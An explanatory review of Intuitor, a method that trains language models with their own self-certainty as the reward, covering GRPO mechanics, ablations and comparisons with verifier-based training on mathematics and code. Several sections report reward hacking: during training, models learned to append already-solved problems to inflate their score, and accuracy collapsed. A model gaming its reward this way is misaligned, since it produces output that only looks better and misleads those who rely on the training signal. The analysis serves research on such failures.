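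A second limitation is that the test mixes responses to different problems. Kang and colleagues found that average self-certainty fell as MATH problems got harder, for both correct and incorrect responses. Correct responses come disproportionately from easy problems, so they would tend to score higher overall even if right solutions scored no higher than wrong ones to the same problem.

Zhou and colleagues give an example of two questions with ten responses each. For the first question, nine responses are correct and all ten score 1. For the second, one response is correct and all ten score 0. Across all 20 responses, a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one with probability 0.9, counting ties as half. Within either question that probability is 0.5, so the score can't help choose among responses to the same question.

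On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, every measure was better at identifying which questions a model usually answered correctly than at identifying which responses to a given question were correct. This held for all five models. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, all four measures were close to chance at identifying correct responses to the same question. Self-certainty did better than entropy at this task for three of the models, on which entropy was near or below chance.

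Intuitor compares responses to the same prompt, so it needs a model's self-certainty to be higher for better responses to that prompt. Recognizing which questions are easy doesn't help. The MATH500 test does not isolate the ability Intuitor needs, but best-of-N selection does. The gains from best-of-N selection show that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has at least some of this ability, though the results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that other models may have very little.

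They also found that information about a question's difficulty appeared early in a response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end. In four of the five models, the gap between the top and twentieth logits separated correct from incorrect responses to the same question best when measured on the tokens of the final answer. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so a two-token answer in a 1,000-token response gets only 0.2% of the weight.

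### Paying for lower certainty

In image generation, higher self-certainty can be a sign of worse output. Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, studied Janus-Pro, a model that writes a short description of an image and then produces the image token by token. Its self-certainty on the image tokens fell when they trained it on scores from external image-judging models, whereas a language model's self-certainty rose when they trained it on mathematics with a verifier. Images with high self-certainty tended to be plain and uniform, with less detail than those with lower self-certainty.

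They therefore used GRPO with *negative* self-certainty as the reward, on both the description and the image. After 800 steps, the one-billion-parameter model's score had risen by 13.3% on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether objects have the right attributes and relations, and by 28.8% on WISE, which tests world knowledge. These results were close to those from training on four external rewards together. Fifteen people chose the best of three images for each of 100 prompts. They picked this model's image 45% of the time, the externally rewarded model's 42%, and the original model's 13%. The gains were smaller for the seven-billion-parameter version, whose WISE score rose only from 0.46 to 0.47, while external rewards raised it to 0.50.

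When Chen and colleagues reversed the sign for the image tokens, so that training raised self-certainty, image quality dropped quickly. Lowering self-certainty on the written descriptions also worked better than raising it, so the difference isn't simply between text and images. A mathematical solution has to reach one particular answer, but a prompt for a picture leaves many details open, and a model that always takes the most predictable option may produce a dull picture.

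They compared the two KL directions by using $-\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)$ and $-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)$ as rewards. The first is negative self-certainty, and the second equals entropy minus a constant. Negative self-certainty gave better images, which they consider consistent with self-certainty's advantage over entropy in text. They describe the KL direction in self-certainty as "mode-covering" and the one in entropy as "mode-seeking". The experiment supports the choice of direction for this model, but it doesn't show why that direction works.

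*IRIS* is evidence against treating confidence as a general sign of quality. Its training used no external reward, but the decision to lower self-certainty was based on what happened under external rewards, one of which came from human preferences. For an unfamiliar task, someone would need similar evidence to decide whether to reward higher or lower self-certainty. The relationship can reverse even within question answering. Althoubi found that, with the same weights, a higher log-probability of the answer predicted correctness when a model's reasoning mode was off and error when it was on.

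### From selection to training

Best-of-N selection limits how much a flawed score can affect the output. It can return only one of the N sampled responses, and the chance that a given response is among them is at most N times its original probability. With 64 samples, no response can become more than 64 times as likely. In training, each update changes the model that writes the next samples, so increases can compound until text that the original model would almost never have written becomes common.

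Kang and colleagues suggested in the earlier version of their paper that training could maximise self-certainty. They also inferred from their length plots that a model could not raise its score by adding meaningless reasoning. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to maximise self-certainty, using the original model to compute the score throughout. Around step 100, the model being trained learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its responses. The responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Length had not predicted self-certainty among ordinary samples, but there was little reason to expect this kind of padding in those samples. Training remained stable when Zhao and colleagues instead computed the score with the current model, so that the scorer changed along with the responses.

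## How is a model trained on its own self-certainty?

In each cycle of Intuitor's training, the model writes several responses to each problem in a batch. Intuitor computes the self-certainty of each response, compares the scores of responses to the same problem, and adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. The adjusted model then writes the responses for the next batch. Zhao and colleagues took everything except the score from GRPO, which they chose because it had worked for DeepSeek-R1 and because many open-source projects already used it.

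### From scores to advantages

For each query $q$, the program samples a group of $G$ responses, $o_1, \dots, o_G$, and computes their self-certainty scores, $u_1, \dots, u_G$. GRPO then converts each score into an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{u_i - \mathrm{mean}(u_1,\dots,u_G)}{\mathrm{std}(u_1,\dots,u_G)}.$$

A response's advantage is how many standard deviations its score is above or below its group's average. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

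Suppose a group of four responses has scores of 20, 21, 21.5 and 23.5, and only the first response reaches the right answer. The mean score is 21.5, so the deviations are −1.5, −0.5, 0 and 2. Their squares average 1.625, which gives a standard deviation of 1.27. The table compares Intuitor's advantages with those from a verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Response | Answer | Self-certainty | Advantage in Intuitor | Advantage with a verifier |
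|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 20 | −1.18 | 1.73 |
| 2 | Wrong | 21 | −0.39 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Wrong | 21.5 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Wrong | 23.5 | 1.57 | −0.58 |

Intuitor makes the only correct response less likely and one of the wrong ones more likely. Its advantages would be the same if all four answers were right, or all wrong, because the calculation doesn't use correctness. The method improves accuracy only if, over many groups, the better responses tend to score higher.

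Some programs divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when they compute the standard deviation. That shrinks all the advantages in a group by the same factor, here to −1.02, −0.34, 0 and 1.36.

Subtracting the mean removes the overall level of the scores, so recognising easy problems doesn't help Intuitor. If every response to an easy problem scores 5 points more than every response to a hard one, that gap doesn't affect the advantages.

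Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 20, 20.01, 20.015 and 20.035 give the same advantages as the scores in the table, although the gaps are a hundred times smaller. The squared advantages in a group always add up to $G$, so a group with trivial differences counts as much as a group with large ones. If the four responses are the same solution in slightly different words, the advantages may reflect only the wording.

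If a binary verifier marks all four responses correct, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the reward has no effect on the weights. Self-certainty scores almost never tie exactly, so Intuitor produces an update from almost every group. It can therefore learn from problems that the model always solves or never solves, but it also keeps changing the model's responses to problems that the model already solves every time.

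Standardising the scores in a group of $G$ responses keeps each advantage from exceeding $\sqrt{G-1}$, however far one score lies above the rest. This limit is 1.73 for a group of four and 2.45 for the groups of seven in the main experiments. It matters because self-certainty has no upper bound, and Kang and colleagues had found that some responses have spuriously high self-certainty. Such a response still gets the largest advantage in its group, but it can't dominate the whole batch.

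### The clipped update

GRPO next adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase this objective, averaged over queries and sampled groups:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{1}{G\,T_i}\Big(\min\big[c_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(c_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big).$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $c_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token at position $t$ under the current weights, divided by that token's probability under the weights that produced the sample. A ratio of 1.1 means the token has become 10% more likely since sampling.

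The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of that range. Zhao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. Suppose a token in response 4 had a probability of 0.5 when the program sampled it. The advantage is positive, so raising the probability increases the objective, but only up to 0.6. Beyond that, the clipped term is constant and the token contributes no further gradient. For a token in response 1 with the same initial probability, the advantage is negative, and lowering the probability stops increasing the objective at 0.4.

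Clipping protects against large changes based on one batch of samples. It matters only if the algorithm takes several steps on the same responses, because on the first step after sampling the two sets of weights are identical and every ratio equals 1. The limits reset with each new batch, so a token's probability can still change a lot over a whole run.

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If response 4 contains five sound steps and one arithmetic slip, the update makes the slip more likely along with the rest. Self-certainty depends on all the tokens, whereas a verifier checks only the final answer, and Zhao and colleagues call self-certainty "inherently process-aware" for this reason. But Intuitor averages the score into a single number before the update, so a step with low self-certainty lowers the advantage of every token in the response, not only the tokens in that step.

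How much an update changes a sampled token's log-probability depends on the probability the token already had. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the token's own logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.7 for one with probability 0.3. Most of the direct effect of an update therefore falls on positions where the model was undecided, such as the choice of a method or the next number, even though the score weights every position equally.

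The factor $1/T_i$ divides each response's weight evenly among its tokens. Each token in a 2,000-token response therefore has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 200-token response with the same advantage. As a result, a long response with a below-average score is penalized less per token than a short one with the same score.

The last term in the objective is the KL penalty. GRPO subtracts it after computing the advantages, so standardising the rewards doesn't rescale it. This makes $\beta$ easier to choose for an unfamiliar reward. Self-certainty scores might lie around 10 for one model and 20 for another, but the advantages have the same spread for both.

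### Two ways to raise expected self-certainty

With a verifier, the reward for a given response is fixed, so training can raise the average reward only by changing which responses the model writes. Self-certainty depends on the model's own weights, $\theta$, so training can also raise the average by changing the score that a given response gets.

The gradient of the expected score shows both. The expected score is a sum over all possible responses of their probability times their score, and the product rule splits its gradient into two parts:

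$$\nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\,u_\theta(q,o) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[u_\theta(q,o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big]}_{\text{sampling term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta u_\theta(q,o)\big]}_{\text{scoring term}}.$$

The sampling term, derived using $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, makes high-scoring responses more likely without changing their scores. The scoring term raises the scores of responses while their probabilities stay fixed.

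Suppose a model can write only two responses, each with probability 0.5, and their scores are 23 and 20. The expected score is 21.5. If the probability of the first response rises to 0.6, the expected score rises to 21.8 and the model's output changes. If the probabilities instead stay at 0.5 but every very unlikely token in the vocabulary becomes $e$ times less likely at every position, both scores rise by about 1. The expected score then rises to about 22.5, a larger gain, even though the model still writes the same text.

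Intuitor uses only the sampling term. It computes each score with the current model and then treats the score as a constant, as it would a verifier's reward. In the two-response example, raising both scores by 1 would not change the advantages.

In the direct optimisation that ended in collapse, Zhao and colleagues used negative self-certainty as the loss, the quantity that training reduces. A response's tokens are fixed once sampled, so differentiating its score gives only the scoring term. Self-certainty rose quickly. Accuracy also rose at first, which they take as a sign that the score is related to something useful.

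The collapse is consistent with the gradient of self-certainty, which doesn't vanish near a one-hot distribution, so training can keep raising the score indefinitely. Direct optimisation also raises the score of every sampled response, including the worst in each group, whereas Intuitor makes the worst ones less likely. The experiment therefore changed both which part of the gradient was used and whether responses were compared within groups. Zhao and colleagues attribute Intuitor's stability to its use of self-certainty as a relative weight, but this experiment alone can't separate the two explanations.

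The scores still change when the scoring term is left out. All the probabilities come from the same weights, so making some responses more likely also changes the next-token distributions inside them. Self-certainty rises in Intuitor training as a side effect of these changes. It also rises in training with a verifier, where the objective doesn't include it.

### Online and frozen scoring

Intuitor scores each batch with the current model, which Zhao and colleagues call online scoring. They compared it with frozen scoring, in which a copy of the model from before training computes every score. Frozen scoring removes the scoring term, since the scores don't depend on the weights being trained. It might seem safer because the model can't raise its reward by altering the scorer.

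Frozen scoring turned out to be the less stable option. Near step 100, the model began padding its responses with a problem it had already solved. Extra length alone doesn't raise self-certainty, but extra text with a higher score than the rest does. If a 300-token solution averages 16 and the model adds 300 tokens that average 20, the score of the whole response rises to 18. An already solved problem plausibly scores high because little in it is uncertain. The padded responses therefore got higher advantages and became more common.

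By step 100 of this experiment, the model had trained on about 22,400 responses, less than half of the roughly 52,000 in a main run, although it had gone through more updates. Each update used 224 responses, compared with 896 in the main experiments, which ran for 58 steps.

Zhao and colleagues tested online scoring with the same small batches and found it stable. They attribute this to the reward changing along with the model, which leaves the model no fixed target to exploit. This is a reasonable explanation of the comparison, but it doesn't explain why padding should stop working. The current model can also be very certain on an extra, easy problem, which would raise the average over positions in the same way.

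The weakness still seems to affect larger models. When they applied their original settings to Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, training collapsed at the very start. Even before training, the 7B model would solve the given problem and then go on to an unrelated one, and training made this more common. They obtained stable runs by simplifying the instructions in the prompt, lowering the learning rate, and sampling more responses per problem. Online scoring had prevented the padding in one experiment with a small model, but it was not enough with these larger models.

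For larger-scale training, they suggest updating the scorer periodically or alternating between frozen and online scoring, but they tested neither schedule.

### The KL penalty and the number of samples

Zhao and colleagues varied $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, while training Qwen2.5-3B on MATH. The table gives accuracies in percent. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

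| $\beta$ | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 | 37.7 |
| 0 | 80.9 | 59.8 | 8.1 | 39.0 | 35.9 |
| 0.0001 | 79.3 | 61.6 | 9.0 | 36.4 | 35.4 |
| 0.005 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 | 37.9 |
| 0.01 | 80.3 | 61.8 | 13.0 | 39.4 | 37.1 |

The penalty made little difference on the two mathematics benchmarks. Scores on MATH500 differed by at most 2 points between penalty settings, or ten problems out of 500, which is about the sampling error in a single score. The model also improved on both benchmarks without a penalty, so the penalty wasn't necessary for training on mathematics to work over a run of this length.

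The penalty had a much larger effect on programming. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 9.3% to 8.1% without a penalty but rose to 15.3% with $\beta = 0.005$. MMLU-Pro scores fell by about 2 points with no penalty or a very weak one and held nearly steady with stronger ones. Zhao and colleagues explain that Intuitor gets no outside feedback, so the penalty has to keep the model from drifting towards degenerate text. The training problems were all mathematical, so damage to other abilities would not necessarily show in the mathematics scores.

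The pattern is not entirely regular. CRUXEval-O accuracy was lower at 0.0001 than at zero, and most scores on the tasks outside mathematics were slightly lower at 0.01 than at 0.005. Each figure is a single score, so the exact best value is uncertain. Comparing the values also required test suites and answer keys, because self-certainty does not indicate which $\beta$ is best. Someone who used Intuitor because no verifier existed would have to choose the penalty without them.

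Sampling 14 responses per problem instead of 7 also raised the 3B model's accuracy, from 61.2% to 64.4% on MATH500 and from 79.2% to 81.4% on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to the larger group's steadier estimates of the mean and standard deviation, which make the advantages depend less on which responses were sampled. But the larger groups also doubled the number of responses the model wrote, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

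### Training settings

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, two small base models from Alibaba. Each update used seven responses to each of 128 problems, so a run of 58 updates covered 7,424 problems, almost one pass over the 7,500 in the MATH training set. The runs on the 7B and 14B models also made about one pass, in smaller batches. A separate run trained the 3B model on 3,200 programming problems from Codeforces, a contest site.

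The next table gives the settings from the paper's appendix. Where the paper's prose has a different value, it follows in brackets.

| Setting | MATH, 1.5B and 3B | MATH, 7B and 14B | Codeforces, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems per update | 128 | 64 | 64 |
| Responses per problem | 7 | 14 (16) | 14 |
| Updates | 58 | 117 | 50 |
| Learning rate | $3\times10^{-6}$ ($3\times10^{-5}$) | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ ($1\times10^{-5}$) |
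| KL penalty, $\beta$ | 0.0005 (0.005) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Longest response, in tokens | 3,072 | 3,072 | 2,048 |

For the 1.5B and 3B models, the paper gives two values of $\beta$ that differ by a factor of ten, and two learning rates that also differ by a factor of ten. The README that Zhao and colleagues published with their code gives neither setting. The main scores for the 3B model match the scores for $\beta = 0.005$ on all six benchmarks in the penalty experiment, which did not include 0.0005. The value of $\beta$ in the paper's prose, 0.005, is therefore almost certainly correct.

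The evidence favours the learning rate given in the appendix. Zhao and colleagues report that the 7B model improved briefly and then deteriorated at a rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, and that lowering the rate to $1\times10^{-6}$ fixed this. They also say they had to reduce the original rate for larger models, which is consistent with these results if the original rate was $3\times10^{-6}$. This evidence is less conclusive than the evidence on $\beta$, but an error in the learning rate would matter more to anyone repeating the work, since a threefold difference decided whether the 7B run succeeded.

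In all the runs, the program sampled at temperature 0.9. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of the updates and then declined along a cosine curve, so the last updates changed the weights much less than the earlier ones. The small models were trained on modest hardware, but the example scripts from Zhao and colleagues use 40 A100 graphics processors for the 7B model and 72 for the 14B model.

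The prompt matters more than it would with a verifier. Zhao and colleagues call it the only heuristic in Intuitor and advise trying a different prompt if a model doesn't seem to learn. The prompt for the 1.5B model asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer in a box. The 3B model's prompt adds an instruction to stop immediately after the box, which discourages the padding that appeared under frozen scoring. The prompt for the larger models asks only for a step-by-step solution.

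The model must also follow the prompt to some extent before training, because GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model already produces. When Zhao and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, its accuracy stayed near zero, probably because it had not learned the chat format of the prompts. In a related failure, some models given incomplete, unanswerable questions became more confident in writing further problem-like text than in answering, but they usually recovered once training continued on cleaner data.

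## How does it compare with verifier-based training on mathematics and code?

In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper, Zhao and colleagues claim that Intuitor matches GRPO with a verifier on mathematics and generalises better to code. They are more cautious in the body, where they write that Intuitor does slightly worse overall but markedly better at generating code.

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained two copies of each model on the MATH problems with GRPO, one with a verifier's reward and the other with self-certainty. For the 1.5B and 3B models, they used the same settings for both runs and did not tune either one separately. They then tested the models with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, so each model gives a single, repeatable response to each problem.

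### Mathematics

The table gives accuracies in percent. The first four models are Qwen2.5 base models. The other two, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the Allen Institute's OLMo-2-7B-SFT, had already been trained to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues label the second benchmark MATH for these two, which probably means the same 500 problems.

| Model | GSM8K: before | Verifier | Intuitor | MATH500: before | Verifier | Intuitor |
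|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 | 74.7 | 71.1 | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3 | 82.9 | 87.3 | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 91.7 | 92.3 | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 68.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 69.1 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

Verifier-based training did better on both benchmarks for the two smallest Qwen models. At 3B, Intuitor achieved about three-quarters of the improvement that verifier-based training did. At 7B, the two methods tied on MATH500 and Intuitor led by 4.4 points on GSM8K. At 14B, Intuitor led slightly on both. For Llama and OLMo, the two methods differed by less than 2 points.

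The differences on MATH500 are too small to rank the methods. The largest gap, at 1.5B, is only 3 points, and the 2.4-point gap at 3B amounts to 12 problems out of 500. The standard error of the difference would be about 3 points if the two models had answered separate sets of 500 problems, and it is somewhat smaller because they answered the same ones. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so it gives a more precise comparison. The gaps at 1.5B, 3B and 7B are each two to three standard errors wide, so they probably reflect real differences between the trained models. Two favour the verifier and one favours Intuitor.

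Self-certainty may work better in larger models, perhaps because their confidence is more reliable, but these results can't establish that because the training settings also changed between 3B and 7B. Intuitor had collapsed under the original settings. The new ones suited Intuitor, but the verifier might have done better with others. To separate the effect of size from the effect of the settings, someone would have to tune both methods at each size.

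Majority voting is a serious competitor to Intuitor on problems with a short final answer. When Zhao and colleagues trained the 3B model with a majority-vote reward, it scored 82.0% on GSM8K and 63.6% on MATH500, almost the same as with the verifier and slightly higher than with Intuitor. Llama trained with the majority-vote reward scored 71.0% and 47.2%, slightly lower than with Intuitor.

### The first ten updates

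Early in training, the Qwen models improved faster with Intuitor than with a verifier. Zhao and colleagues tested them after ten updates, which covered 1,280 training problems. The next table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | Verifier, 10 updates | Intuitor, 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.2 | 8.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH500 | 9.0 | 29.6 | 36.8 |
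| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 67.3 | 75.8 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 54.4 | 59.6 | 61.8 |

"Learning to Reason without External Rewards" suggests that a continuous score computed from every token may guide learning better than a single judgement of right or wrong. At least part of the gap for the 1.5B model has a simpler explanation. When all seven responses in a group are wrong, Intuitor still updates the model, but training with the verifier does not. If each response had a 9% chance of being right, about half of the groups would be entirely wrong, and the share would be higher in practice because some problems are much harder than others. Some of the early improvement also comes from learning to produce readable answers, which doesn't require knowing which answers are right.

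At 3B, Intuitor's scores after ten updates are slightly higher than its final scores after 58, which are 79.2% on GSM8K and 61.2% on MATH500. Over the same period, the verifier-trained model improved from 75.8% to 82.6% on GSM8K and from 59.6% to 63.6% on MATH500. Intuitor is therefore ahead if training stops after ten updates, but behind after one full pass through the data.

If self-certainty helps most at the start, it might serve as a warm-up for training with a verifier. Zhao and colleagues trained the 3B model for one pass with Intuitor and a second pass with the verifier. It scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with the verifier. On GSM8K the two schedules were nearly equal, at 83.8% and 83.4%. They also averaged the advantages from the two rewards throughout a single pass, which gave 63.2% on MATH500 and 81.7% on GSM8K, no better than the verifier alone.

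In one run, the warm-up helped the model solve 14 more MATH500 problems. Jin and colleagues tested the warm-up on code by taking models at various stages of self-certainty training on programming problems and training each for 40 more updates with a verifier that ran unit tests. They found no significant improvement over using the verifier from the start.

### From mathematics to code

More surprisingly, the Intuitor paper claims that training on mathematics with self-certainty improves programming more than training on mathematics with a verifier does. The next table covers the same models as before, trained only on MATH. Each cell gives scores in percent before training, after training with the verifier, and after Intuitor. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write whole programs, and CRUXEval-O tests whether it can predict what a short program will output. AlpacaEval 2.0 tests how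 well a model follows general instructions. A judge model, here GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a reference model, and the score is the length-corrected percentage of wins.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 / 5.6 / 9.9 | 0.0 / 32.8 / 29.6 | 2.1 / 4.0 / 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.3 / 8.5 / 15.3 | 23.6 / 34.1 / 41.6 | 3.7 / 6.9 / 7.1 |
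| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 / 20.0 / 19.0 | 17.8 / 53.8 / 57.4 | 4.5 / 8.5 / 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.0 / 29.6 / 30.0 | 49.1 / 52.0 / 56.0 | 8.5 / 17.5 / 20.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.6 / 12.7 / 13.4 | 26.5 / 26.6 / 29.3 | 11.1 / 13.6 / 12.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 2.3 / 2.8 / 2.8 | 23.8 / 21.8 / 21.5 | 6.5 / 7.4 / 7.6 |

The headline result is for the 3B model, whose LiveCodeBench accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with Intuitor but fell slightly with the verifier. Intuitor also had a clear lead at 1.5B, but it was a point behind at 7B and only 0.4 points ahead at 14B. The Llama and OLMo results are close to ties. Zhao and colleagues also trained the newer Qwen3-14B with Intuitor, though not with a verifier for comparison, and its LiveCodeBench accuracy went from 35.8% to 35.6%. Intuitor's clear advantage in writing programs is therefore limited to two small models from one family.

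Even at 3B, Intuitor's advantage depends on the KL penalty. With no penalty or a very weak one, Intuitor scored about the same as the verifier-trained model. Zhao and colleagues report the verifier-trained model at only one penalty setting, so it is unclear whether another setting would have raised its score too.

Intuitor's advantage is more consistent on CRUXEval-O. It scored 7.5 points higher than verifier-based training at 3B and about 4 points higher at 7B and 14B, but about 3 points lower at 1.5B. With 800 test problems, a 4-point gap is roughly one and a half standard errors, so the 7B and 14B results are each suggestive and together provide somewhat stronger evidence. On AlpacaEval, Intuitor scored higher for every model except Llama, with the largest lead at 7B.

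Training without reference answers does not by itself improve transfer. The 3B majority-vote model, which was also trained without them, scored 8.6% on LiveCodeBench, close to the verifier-trained model, and 29.9% on CRUXEval-O, below it. Unlike self-certainty, the majority-vote and verifier rewards depend only on the final answer. Intuitor's responses to the MATH problems also became significantly longer during training than those of the other two 3B models. Either difference could help with code.

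### Reasoning written before code

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Intuitor's models often explain a plan in ordinary language before writing a program, while the verifier-trained models usually start with the program. They suggest this habit contributes to the Intuitor models' better scores. This is plausible because once a model has written down the cases a program must handle, they can influence every line of the code. Zhao and colleagues connect the habit to the reward by arguing that more detailed reasoning makes a model more certain of what follows.

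The paper's examples only partly support this. In one, the model has to count the passengers over 60 in a list of strings, where two characters of each string give the passenger's age. The Intuitor model lists four steps before writing a short loop. The verifier-trained model writes the same loop, line for line, without listing the steps.

In a second problem, cards with the letters a, b and c are in a row, and the task is to decide whether at most one swap can put them in order. The prompt ends with an answer template, a code block containing only the comment "YOUR CODE HERE". The Intuitor model writes a plan and a program, while the verifier-trained model returns the template unchanged. On a related problem, the verifier-trained model replies that it can't assist with the request. It attempts neither problem, so both responses would fail regardless of its programming ability.

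Another example in the paper suggests that the empty template comes from the base model. Zhao and colleagues followed the 3B model's answers to one LiveCodeBench problem while Intuitor trained it on MATH. The model returned the empty template before training and after 10 and 20 updates. After 30 updates it wrote a plan and an incorrect program. After 40 it solved the problem, and it still solved it at the end of training. Training with Intuitor therefore stopped the model from returning the template on this problem, but the model trained with the verifier still returned it on at least one other.

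This could account for much of the difference at 3B. If the verifier-trained model often returns a blank template, its 8.5% depends on how often it writes any code as well as on how good that code is. Blank responses would also explain why its score barely differs from the base model's 9.3%. At 7B, where the base model scored only 2.6%, training with the verifier raised accuracy to 20.0% and Intuitor's advantage disappeared, perhaps because both trained models had learned to attempt the problems. The paper doesn't give the number of blank responses for each model, so this explanation is a guess.

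Zhao and colleagues trained a 3B model on programming problems with Intuitor and sorted its answers to ten randomly chosen LiveCodeBench questions into three groups: no valid code, valid code alone, and valid code with reasoning. Early in training, invalid answers became rarer and accuracy rose. Reasoning before the code, which is supposed to explain the improvement, became common only later, so at least the first part of the improvement came from producing valid programs. Ten questions are too few to show how much the reasoning added afterwards.

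The CRUXEval-O prompt calls for both the reasoning and the answer in JSON, a structured format. The Intuitor model tends to reason freely before filling in the JSON fields. In the printed example, a function receives an empty string and returns an empty string. Here too, both models find the correct answer but present it differently. The Intuitor model writes two quotation marks in the answer field, Python's notation for an empty string, while the verifier-trained model leaves the field empty. A checker that requires the Python notation would probably accept only the first answer.

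An experiment could separate these explanations by instructing the verifier-trained model to plan before it writes code, and by making the Intuitor model start directly with the program. If the first change closed the gap, the verifier-trained model was already able to match the Intuitor model but did not plan without being told to. The paper doesn't include this experiment or a count of the problems each model left unattempted, which would also help.

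### Training on programming problems

Zhao and colleagues also trained the 3B model with Intuitor on programming problems from Codeforces. After 50 updates it scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench and 41.1% on CRUXEval-O. Training on MATH gave almost the same scores, 15.3% and 41.6%, so using programming problems gave no additional benefit for programming. Its mathematics scores also rose, to 74.3% on GSM8K and 57.2% on MATH500, though less than with training on MATH.

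When they continued training the code-trained model on MATH, it reached 80.8% on GSM8K and 64.4% on MATH500, compared with 79.2% and 61.2% for the model trained on MATH alone. They conclude that training in one domain does not hinder later training in another. The comparison doesn't show that code is useful preparation for mathematics, because the code-trained model also had 50 more updates.

These runs lack a control with unit tests, so they can't show whether self-certainty can replace a verifier for code. Jin and colleagues made that comparison. Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song worked on both Intuitor and this study, so the comparison is unlikely to be unfair to the method. The study used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and 6,753 programming-contest problems with extensive tests. For each problem,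 the model wrote 16 responses of up to 8,192 tokens.

After 100 updates, about one pass through the training problems, the model trained with unit tests as the verifier had an accuracy of 15.4% on LiveCodeBench, averaged over four sampled responses per question. The accuracy of the model trained on self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by update 200, the steepest decline among the four certainty-based rewards in the study. A fairer comparison is at update 80, with up to 16,000 tokens allowed per response. At that point, the verifier-trained model solved 17.9% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 14.7% for the best of the certainty-based rewards, which was not self-certainty.

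Before that, a certainty reward based on entropy had reached 16.6% after only 30 updates, above the verifier's score at update 100. The 3B model's results on mathematics were similar, with an internal reward leading at first and the verifier then overtaking it.

Jin and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which Zhao and colleagues had found Intuitor needs to do well on code. With the penalty, the self-certainty model might have stayed closer to the verifier's result. The starting models also differ. Qwen2.5-3B could improve on LiveCodeBench by learning to fill in a template and to plan before coding. The distilled model had much less of this kind to learn, because it already reasoned at length, with responses averaging about 7,300 tokens near the start of training. The study by Jin and colleagues is therefore more relevant to models that already reason, and in it unit tests worked better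 than self-certainty.

### Were the starting scores too low?

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, three of them about rewards based on a model's own confidence. They compared the accuracy each paper reported for the model before training with the developers' official figures or a standardised evaluation by other researchers. Most of the papers reported a starting accuracy that was significantly too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original model did under a proper evaluation.

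Chandak and colleagues list ordinary reasons for such errors. A prompt may ask for an unfamiliar answer format, a program may fail to find the answer in the response, or the limit on response length may be too short. The sampling temperature also matters, as does including a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). They argue that if training mainly teaches a model to cope with the test's format, it hasn't added any reasoning ability, since a better prompt would have achieved the same improvement without training.

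*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the audit by the technology writer Baobao Algorithm Notes, lists the Intuitor paper among the seven. The summary says that Zhao and colleagues tested the base model without solved examples and with an unsuitable output format, and that the model trained with Intuitor did not surpass the base model's official few-shot accuracy. This account is second-hand and gives no figures for Intuitor, so we can't tell from it how large the error was or which benchmarks it affected.

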